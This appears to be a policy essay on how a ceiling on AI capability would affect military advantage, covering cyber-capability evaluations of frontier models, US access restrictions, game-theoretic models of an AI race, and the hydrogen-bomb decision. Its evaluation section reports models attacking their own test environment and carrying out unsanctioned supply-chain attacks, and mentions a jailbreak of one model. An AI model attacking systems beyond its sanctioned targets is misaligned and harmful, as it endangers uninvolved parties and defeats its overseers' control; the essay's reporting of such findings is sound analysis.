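Most networks that matter to an army are harder to attack than The Last Ones, the simulated network. It has no human defenders or software to detect intruders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure the network could be completed and gave the model its initial access. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

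Alarms alone could greatly reduce the success rate. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of an alarm that ended the attack, only about 19% of otherwise successful runs would reach the end, and the newer version's success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%. With a 1% chance at each step, it would fall to about 43%. AISI has not measured these chances, so a general cannot tell from the simulation which figure to expect.

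Later tests used more realistic targets. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattack in its own risk framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's staff gave it the source code of a widely used browser, a goal, and no advice. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the browser and could run commands on the computer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The attack worked only on a build that lacked some of the usual protections, but 12 hours later Astra had adapted it to the official release. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

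The security firm Irregular, which tested Astra together with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its FrontierCyber test uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a common database system and a mobile phone. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

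The two accounts are consistent if "hardened" covers a wide range of systems. A browser on a laboratory computer is difficult to break into, but nobody is monitoring it for intruders, and OpenAI supplied the source code. Defenders would monitor an air defence network and keep its code secret. Secrecy may protect less than monitoring. When OpenAI gave Astra finished programs without their source code, Astra worked out 99.2% of them within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

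A military user would also need to know that the model attacks only the targets it is given. OpenAI tested whether its models would attack the surrounding test system instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. AISI, using a different simulation, found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people download, more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI has since cautioned that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A tool that might attack a neutral country's hospital on its own initiative is less useful to a government than one would expect from its test scores, and more dangerous in a crisis.

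### Who was allowed to use it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival AI labs and companies. The project was meant to let defenders find flaws before attackers had a similar tool. AISI also had access, so one allied government could run its own tests of the model.

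The US government was stricter with Anthropic's next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received an order to suspend access to both for foreign nationals. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" and that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans.

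Washington issued the order as an export control directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, treats it as an escalation in the use of such controls on AI. The order came three days after the public launch of Fable 5. In March the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, called the shutdown a major escalation in a growing showdown between the company and the Trump administration. Some of the motive may therefore have been political.

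Anthropic's own explanation was narrower. According to Geo News' *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI after US bans foreign access* (2026), the company understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. If so, the order was meant to prevent misuse and is weak evidence that Washington was protecting a lead over Beijing. But a rule based on nationality is an odd way to prevent misuse, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

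The ban does not seem to have lasted. By the autumn, AISI was examining why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during one of the institute's own tests. This suggests that British officials had the model, although they may have run the test before the order. Even a short ban is relevant to a ceiling, because it shows that Washington was willing to give up absolute gains for security. To keep foreigners from using the models, it also took them from American firms that were using them for ordinary work. It clearly valued security highly, whether it feared a rival state or a criminal with a jailbreak.

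OpenAI restricted Astra without being ordered to. It first gave a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, and planned to give more defenders access later.

### How long a lead in cyberattack lasts

A lead over China has military value only while it lasts. In July 2026 AISI compared American models with the best Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. On the simulated networks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks and did worse on the networks. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

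The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measured general ability rather than hacking and got a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier (CAISI, 2026).

AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence came within weeks, from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6 had got in February, so by that measure the lag was five months.

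Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning known flaws into working attacks. The testers gave it 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it for 20 of the 41 on average. A state can therefore lose its lead in attacking weak networks within months but keep its lead in writing new attacks for longer, and the ability to write new attacks matters more against a well-defended enemy.

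A lag of several months matters more when the frontier is moving faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a follower 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as the leader can. The performance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 makes it possible, but does not establish, that the doubling time has since fallen to three months. If it has, the same lag would limit the follower to tasks between a fifth and two-fifths as long.

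These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. A Chinese laboratory could have a better unreleased model, and the Chinese military could have access to it. American agencies may likewise use models without the safeguards that limit ordinary customers. The benefits of a lead can also outlast it. An agency that breaks into a rival's networks during a six-month lead may keep its access for years, until somebody finds the intrusion.

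A ceiling would end this kind of lead. While the frontier keeps moving, a leader can stay half a year ahead indefinitely, but once both sides have to stop at the same level, the follower catches up. If governments had frozen AI at the level of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the usual lag had held, Chinese open-weight models would have matched it between August and November. After that, the advantage would have gone to whichever side had more chips, better operators and better access to the other's networks. The United States, as the leader, would give up more here than China.

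### Military AI that a ceiling would leave alone

Most of the AI that armies use today is far less capable than Mythos Preview. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out vehicles and people in drone video, because there were too few analysts to watch it all. Similar software now helps officers match sensor reports with possible targets and decide which unit should strike. Its value comes from speed, since targets such as mobile missile launchers soon move.

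Intelligence agencies can use language models to translate intercepted messages, summarise them and flag the few that a person should read. Superintelligence might find a pattern across a million messages that no analyst would notice, but a ceiling would do little to stop an agency from working through its backlog of unread messages.

Drones need even less general intelligence. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so engineers have fitted some drones with image recognition that steers them over the last stretch to the target. The software only has to recognise a tank, and it has to run on a cheap chip that could not hold a model able to do research. The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, announced in September 2026, could also do its work under any seriously proposed ceiling. Trump and Xi's agreement that humans should be involved in military AI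 decisions affects how armies may use such tools but does not limit what the tools can do.

Permitted systems would also keep improving. AISI found that the May version of Mythos Preview did better than the April version, though it was not a new model, and that its scores kept rising as it spent more tokens. Prices also fall. A full-length run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at advertised prices, though that model was much worse at the simulated attack. An army could keep finding better uses for a fixed level of AI for years, as air forces did with the guided bombs that gave the American-led coalition its lead in 1991.

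Some of this value is defensive, and both sides could share it. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, OpenAI had it write reports and patches, and sent its findings to the people who maintain the software. Reporting a browser flaw makes everyone who uses the browser safer, in China as well as America, but an intelligence agency that keeps the flaw secret to use it gains an advantage until someone else finds it.

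### Usable value and decisive value

The evidence supports two views of how much military advantage armed forces would lose under a ceiling. The first is that most of the military value a state could use lies below the ceiling. Drones, faster targeting, translation and attacks on badly defended networks would all remain available, and armies are still learning how to use them. Mitre's point that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first supports this view, because a ceiling would leave plenty to adopt.

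The second view is that permitted systems cannot give either side a decisive advantage, because both sides will soon have them. Only a system that could defeat fully hardened targets, or design some other decisive weapon, would change who can threaten whom, and a ceiling would forbid such a system. Irregular's result fits this view, since Astra broke into much ordinary software but failed against the hardest targets.

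The two views are compatible, because one is about the value a state can count on and the other is about a large gain it will probably never get. Suppose a government thinks decisive advantage would be worth 100 times as much as everything it can do with permitted systems. If it thinks its chance of getting that advantage is 1%, the two have equal expected value. At 0.1%, the permitted uses are worth ten times as much as the chance of decisive advantage, and at 10% the reverse is true. The government should also count what it gains when its rival gives up the same chance. For the United States and China, the low odds of defeating a nuclear deterrent favour the first view. A government that thinks the odds are much higher has good reason to prefer the second.

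The second view also assumes that hardened targets will hold out until superintelligence arrives, and Astra gives some reason to doubt it. It solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as the model before it, while remaining well short of the best humans at many other tasks. A model one or two generations later might succeed against fully hardened targets and still be below a ceiling on superintelligence. That would not be enough to disarm a nuclear power, whose command networks may have no connection to the outside world, but it could cripple many other targets.

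What a state keeps therefore depends on where the ceiling is.

| Ceiling | Military uses a state keeps | Military uses it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| At the level of Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Drones, targeting support, intelligence analysis, attacks on weakly defended networks | Astra's greater skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws |
| At the level of GPT-6 Astra | All of the above, plus attacks on much widely used software | Attacks on fully hardened targets, if later models could manage them |
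| At AGI, short of superintelligence | Nearly everything that skilled human staff can do, on a far larger scale | Weapons and methods that only superhuman research could produce |
| On automated AI research, with no limit on other abilities | Everything that existing models can do, and whatever human researchers can still add | The rapid progress that might follow once AI does most AI research |

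The last row is easy to underestimate. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical for cyberattack, but found that it does not reach even the lower "High" level for improving AI. A ceiling defined by automated research would therefore have allowed OpenAI to build Astra, even though OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Armed forces would find such a ceiling easy to accept because it would take little from them at first. A government worried about hacking would need a separate limit on cyber ability, which would take from its own intelligence agencies something they already use.

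## How military advantage enters models of the AI race

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can separate what a state loses under a cap that both sides keep from what it gains by breaking the cap alone. Since 2025, researchers have published several models of a two-country race towards advanced AI. Most of them include military advantage in a single number, the value of reaching it first. This is a shortcoming because, for two equal rivals, military advantage can add nothing to the average value of a race and still add a great deal to what either could gain by cheating.

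### Two countries, one winner

The simplest model comes from RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one then builds AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerated, both also lose c, which stands for misuse, war between great powers or loss of control. The countries have an even chance of being first if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x.

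The model is purely algebraic, so this example uses invented values of A = 100, B = 60, c = 20 and x = 0.3. With these values, one country can expect the following.

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 52 |
| Accelerated | 68 | 60 |

If its rival holds back, a country can raise its chance of being first from 50% to 70% by accelerating. Being first is worth 40 more than being second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 8. Accelerating also brings a loss of 20, so the country does better to hold back too. In symbols, accelerating against a cautious rival is worthwhile only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the temptation to break an agreement, before counting the risk.

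If its rival accelerated, a country that held back would still bear the full shared cost and would lower its chance of winning to 30%. In this model, the best reply to acceleration is therefore always acceleration.

When the temptation exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had held back. When c exceeds the temptation, as it does with the numbers above, they are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Both can stay at the baseline and get 80 each, or both can accelerate and get 60 each, and in either case neither gains by changing pace alone.

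Which of these happens depends on how much the countries trust each other. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than the temptation divided by c. With these numbers that is 8/20, or 40%, so a government could be quite suspicious of its rival and still choose restraint.

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a similar table, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and then disputes it. One of its objections is that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. The RAND table leaves out this effect because both countries choose at the same moment. The omission is serious in a coordination game, because a government that accelerates as a precaution may cause the race it feared.

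### The military part of the prize

Abraham and colleagues count military advantage among the rewards of being first, along with new markets and influence over technical standards, but do not give it a separate term. The split below between civilian and military gains is an addition to their model. Let 100 and 60 be the civilian gains alone. Suppose the first country also gains a military advantage worth M. Because this gain is relative, the other country loses M.

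The first country then gets 100 + M and the second gets 60 − M. Together they still get 160, so a country with an even chance of winning expects 80 from a cautious race, however large M is. But the gap between first and second is now 40 + 2M. M counts twice because winning gives a country an advantage over its rival and also keeps the rival from gaining one over it. With M = 50, the first country gets 150 and the second gets 10. The temptation rises from 8 to 28, which is more than the cost of 20, so restraint fails.

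| M | First country gets | Second country gets | Average if both hold back | Temptation to accelerate | Trust a state needs in its rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 80 | 8 | 40% |
| 20 | 120 | 40 | 80 | 16 | 80% |
| 30 | 130 | 30 | 80 | 20 | 100% |
| 50 | 150 | 10 | 80 | 28 | No amount is enough |

The last column shows that restraint becomes difficult well before it becomes impossible. At M = 20 both countries would still prefer a cautious race, but each would have to be 80% sure that the other would be cautious too. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing being that sure about the other's laboratories.

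*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, gives a small nuclear example with the same structure. Building the weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them before its opponent can take 2 from that opponent. Each country gets 0 if neither builds and −1 if both do. If only one builds, it gets 1 and its opponent gets −2. The possible transfer of 2 is the only reason to build, though no transfer happens when both countries make the same choice.

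Abraham and colleagues also require B to be greater than zero, so that the second country always gains something from AGI. In the example, this would keep M below 60. A government that expects the loser to end up at the winner's mercy would put B far below zero. The inequality also applies when B is negative, so the temptation could be much larger than the table shows.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends combining verification with sharing the prize, which reduces the temptation. It argues that inspections can calm the early years of a race, but a country that sees its rival close to success may still rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. In the example, if the winner promised to divide the civilian gains equally, each country would get 80. With M = 50, the temptation would fall from 28 to 20, which only just equals the cost. Sharing cannot reduce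 it much further, because a country cannot share its power over a rival with that rival.

The civilian gap might also close by itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for distinguishing temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing ones. If a country that came second in AGI caught up economically within a few years, A and B would be nearly equal in civilian terms, and M would account for nearly all of the temptation.

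M may be smaller than governments assume. CNAS (2026) argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, and M should therefore be an expected value that allows for failure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest a policy that would lower M further without any agreement. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. If both countries did this and M fell from 50 to 25, the temptation would drop to 18, and restraint could hold again.

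### When the military part does not cancel

M cancels only if the two countries have equal chances and if defeat hurts as much as victory pleases. Neither condition is certain.

Suppose being first is worth 50 militarily and being second is worth −50, and one country has a 70% chance of being first when both go at the same pace. Its expected military value is 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 50, or 20, and its rival's is −20. A ceiling would take 20 from the leader and spare the follower a loss of 20. So a leader that objects to a ceiling on military grounds may be right about its own loss, though a negotiator could in principle compensate it in some other way.

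Compensation gets harder when both countries think they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may reach different conclusions about the balance of power. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each thinks it would lose 10 in military value under a ceiling. They can't both be right, since their true gains and losses must add up to zero, but both would ask for compensation.

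The other exception is a state that fears defeat more than it values victory. China's leaders, for example, might see little use in dominating the United States but find American domination unbearable. If the winner gains 50 and the loser loses 80, the winner ends up with 150 and the loser with −20. The average falls from 80 to 65, so each country expects to lose 15 from the military side of the race and would gain that much from a ceiling that both kept. But the temptation to break the ceiling also rises, from 28 to 34, so a state that fears defeat is more likely to want a ceiling and also more likely to suspect that it has to break one.

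In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponent's most recent move. The researchers could reproduce these patterns with a few conditional strategies, and they attribute them more to competition than to a taste for risk. This is only weak evidence that a state losing the race would be the more dangerous one, because participants in a game have much less at stake than a head of government and no generals or intelligence services to advise them.

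*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much the rivalry matters. The formula explains why nobody pauses alone, since a state that stops while its rival continues becomes less secure. According to the paper, both sides then cut their work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, to the bare minimum.

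The formula also implies that the more a government thinks in purely military terms, the less it should mind a ceiling that actually binds both sides. Suppose both states would reach a capability of 10 if neither stopped. With ψ = 0.5, each would have a security of 5 and would lose all of it under a ceiling that held both capabilities at zero. With ψ = 1, which means that only the lead counts, each would have a security of 0 and would lose nothing. With ψ = 1.5, each would have a security of −5, so the ceiling would make both safer.

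### Many rounds instead of one

Because research goes on for years, Abraham and colleagues also model the two countries as choosing repeatedly instead of once. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability p, and both countries then collect an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. The game ends when one of them builds AGI.

Suppose first that each country has to keep the same pace throughout. If M = 50 and p = 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, and restraint holds only if a cautious country earns at least 0.9 more in each round than it would by accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, because the faster country would probably have better products to sell before AGI arrives. With M = 0, the countries would hold back even if accelerating alone earned a country up to 1.3 more per round than restraint.

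Restraint is easier to sustain if the countries can react to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Breaking the agreement gives a country a one-round head start, which helps only if AGI arrives in that round. The chance of that is 10%, so the temptation falls from 28 to 2.8, far below the loss of 20 from the race that follows. If interim returns are the same at either pace, M could rise to almost 480 before restraint failed.

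All this assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If a country can accelerate secretly for several rounds, the chance that AGI arrives before anybody reacts rises quickly, reaching 65% after ten rounds. With M = 50, restraint survives as long as the rival detects cheating within 11 rounds, which is slightly longer than AGI takes on average. With M = 100, the limit is five rounds. In this version of the game, an agreement is still possible when the military prize is bigger, but inspectors have less time to detect cheating.

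### A moratorium that somebody still wins

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but its algebra is easy to check and correct.

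Each of two states either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W covers hostility between the states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly a win turns into military power. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner. C is the harm from losing control, measured against the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1, since extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

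W has a predecessor, "enmity", in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In that model, each competitor chooses its own level of safety, and enmity, written e, reduces each loser's payoff to 1 − e. Competitors cut safety to improve their chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. Roussel and colleagues replace the choice of safety level with a choice between racing and pausing, and allow the disaster to be worse than defeat.

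Another quantity, σ, describes how uncertain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is small, speed matters a great deal. At σ = 0.1, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%.

This is enough to work out when two equal states would both keep a pause. With W = 1, a pause kept by both is worth 0.5 to each, because each has an even chance of a safe win. If one of them races, it wins 82% of the time and gets nothing when it loses to the cautious state. Each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15C on average, because 15% of its wins end in catastrophe. The two choices are equally good when 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.5, so C is about 1.6. If the states think losing control would be worse than that, neither wants to break the pause.

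With W = 0.7, the loser still gets 0.3. Pausing together is then worth 0.65 to each state, a state gains less by racing, and the threshold falls to about 0.8. For equal states, the threshold is C = W(1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1, where s is the chance that a racing winner stays in control, here 0.85. A similar formula gives the higher value of C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced.

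| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Reducing the winner's advantage, W, by less than a third halves the threshold for a mutual pause. The dispute over nuclear deterrence is partly about how large W is. If a nuclear power could lose the race and still protect its vital interests, W is well below 1 and restraint is easier to keep. Doubling the uncertainty about how far away superintelligence is also roughly halves the threshold, because a state that does not know the distance gains less from a burst of speed.

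The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of some 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control. If the risk were 5%, the threshold for a mutual pause at W = 1 and σ = 0.1 would be about 2.9 instead of 1.6.

The results fall into four "worlds". In the first row of the table, two equal states are in Preemption, where both race, if they put C below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, the same coordination game as in the RAND model, in which each will pause if it believes the other will. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

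The fourth world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both paused, and C is 2. The laggard breaks the moratorium because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader still prefers to pause, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add to the danger.

Unlike M, W lowers the loser's payoff without raising the winner's, so a larger W makes the whole contest worth less to two equal states. When both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.65 at W = 0.7 and 0.5 at W = 1. In this respect Roussel and colleagues describe states that fear losing more than they value winning. As in the RAND example, such states have more reason to race, even though they also have more reason to wish there were no race.

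The paper also argues that governments increasingly take loss of control seriously, which would move them towards a stable moratorium. Its evidence includes opinion polls, open letters, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks and the founding of AI safety institutes. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it concerns only perceptions of C. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that W is very large. A government's estimate of C could rise substantially, but more slowly than its estimate of W.

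### Growth on one side, wonder weapons on the other

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) separates economic from military motives more clearly. The United States and China start in a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth but both choose to sabotage each other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds the possibility that a breakthrough in AGI brings "wonder weapons", and worse again with the possibility of a preemptive strike. In this model, growth is a reason to cooperate, but the expected military payoff from a breakthrough discourages cooperation.

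Root also finds that repeated play adds to the instability, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help. The results may differ because players sabotage each other in Root's game and accelerate in the other. Acceleration does no lasting damage to a rival, who can always speed up in reply, but sabotage might leave the victim weaker in every later round, which gives players more reason to strike early. Root's last version of the model adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, as c does in the other RAND paper.

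### What a lasting ceiling would be worth

These results are less useful to a government considering a ceiling than they seem, because both models compare a reckless race with a careful one, and neither has a payoff for a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the countries is certain to build AGI. Even in their repeated game, the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, so restraint makes AGI safer but doesn't delay it. Roussel and colleagues call their cautious option a moratorium, but one state still wins if both choose it. The leader in their model therefore gives up little by pausing. In the Subversion example, it would keep an 88% chance of winning if its rival also paused, and a real ceiling would remove that chance.

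The RAND example omits a lasting ceiling, but a rough version can be added. Suppose both countries get 0 under the ceiling, meaning nothing beyond what permitted systems already give them. Two countries that race recklessly expect 80 − c each, whatever M is, so both prefer the ceiling once c is greater than 80. A country that secretly breaks the ceiling and succeeds gets 100 + M − c. Successful cheating therefore beats complying while c is below 100 if there is no military value (M = 0), and while c is below 150 if M = 50.

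So there is a range of c in which both countries want the ceiling but each would break it if it could do so unnoticed. Military value widens this range from 80–100 to 80–150. The two countries must then expect a worse catastrophe before they would keep the ceiling without being monitored, though military value does not affect whether they would be better off with a ceiling than with a race. The calculation overstates the temptation to cheat because it assumes that cheating always succeeds.

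*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to valuing a real halt, because both countries in its model stop capability research during a 36-month pause. Each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. Each can expect half of the control in a race, but a country that breaks out alone gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one breaks out and 40% if both race. After subtracting the costs of development, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race 1.0. Breaking out alone is worth 3.2, and waiting while the rival breaks out is worth 0.6. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control.

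Under Gan's formulas, if control is worth 8 instead of 4, the advantage of a mutual pause over a race rises from 1.5 to 2.1, since there is more to lose in a catastrophe. The extra reward for breaking out of the pause triples, from 0.7 to 2.1. In Gan's example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to sustain the pause until about month 19, after which growing stocks of computing power would let a secret programme catch up too fast. Doubling the value of control moves that date up to about month 11. If control is worth only 2, breaking out brings no more reward than keeping the pause.

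In this model, the agreement also ends sooner when the leader has better odds, though for a different reason than in the RAND example. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in a race, the last workable date moves from month 19 to about month 11. Here the follower is tempted to cheat, because a pause that preserves the existing balance now offers it less. The leader loses nothing by pausing, because it keeps its larger share for when the race resumes.

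Gan's answer has the same limit. The payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause includes half of the strategic control, which the countries still collect after the pause ends. Under a permanent ceiling, neither country would collect it, and with Gan's other numbers unchanged the payoff would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7. This is less than the 1.0 from racing, so both countries would refuse the ceiling.

The conclusion reverses if one country gains control at the other's expense. In Gan's model the winner gains control and the loser goes without it. If control means control over the other country, then one side's 4 is the other side's −4, and with equal chances the two cancel. A race is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.8, or −0.2, and a lasting ceiling, worth 0.7, is clearly better. An unanswered breakout would still be worth 3.2. Whether a permanent ceiling looks better than a race thus depends on whether the model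 treats military advantage as adding to the world's total or as something one state takes from another. The second is more accurate for most military value. Gan's numbers leave out the medicines and economic growth that a permanent ceiling might also prevent.

### Belief in first-mover advantage at the table

RAND has tried to observe how officials reason in a crisis, when they do not write down payoff tables. Rich Girven, who works on its "Day After AGI" exercises, reports that the team ran 52 sessions over about a year. Each two-hour session used one of nine scenarios, and the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the players must recommend a course of action to the President.

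*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players' views of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but risk destabilising relations with China. Those who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead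 in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

This is what one would expect if the players were weighing something like (0.5 − x)(A − B) against c. But the evidence is weak, because there were only six sessions, the players' beliefs were not randomly assigned, and people already inclined to confront China may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. The exercises do show that people given the same briefing can disagree about the size of the prize, a possibility Abraham and colleagues rule out by assuming that both countries see the same benefits and risks. The players had to advise the President without knowing whether a first-mover advantage would last, and Predd and colleagues report that the players wanted the government to be able to find this out quickly.

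## Two Cold War decisions, on the hydrogen bomb and on missile defence

The players in RAND's exercises could recommend anything, because no President would act on their advice. American leaders faced a similar choice with real consequences over the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and over missile defence between 1972 and 2002. Both weapons seemed able to decide a war but unlikely to bring much civilian benefit. The records of these decisions are therefore close to direct evidence of how much a government will give up for military advantage alone.

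### A ceiling on the size of bombs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, in which atoms of deuterium, a form of hydrogen, join together. Deuterium is cheap, and adding more of it makes a bigger explosion. American physicists had been studying the idea, which they called the Super, since 1942, but had not found a design that worked.

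In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, years before most American officials expected one. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, proposed responding with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the design of the first atomic bombs. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and none supported the crash programme.

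They wrote that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. They also supported other work on nuclear weapons, asking the AEC to study building more bomb plants, to develop atomic weapons for the battlefield, and to continue work on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient. In effect they proposed a ceiling that ruled out superbombs but allowed more and better weapons of the kinds the United States already had.

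The majority expected a superbomb to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, but to devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because a blast spreads in three dimensions and the area it wrecks grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its energy. Fission bombs could also be made more powerful. In November 1952 the United States tested King, a fission bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, which the physicist Hans Bethe had originally suggested as a substitute for the superbomb. The first superbomb, tested the same month, was 20 times as powerful as King. By the two-thirds rule it could wreck about seven times the area, which is the advantage a country would have given up by stopping at King.

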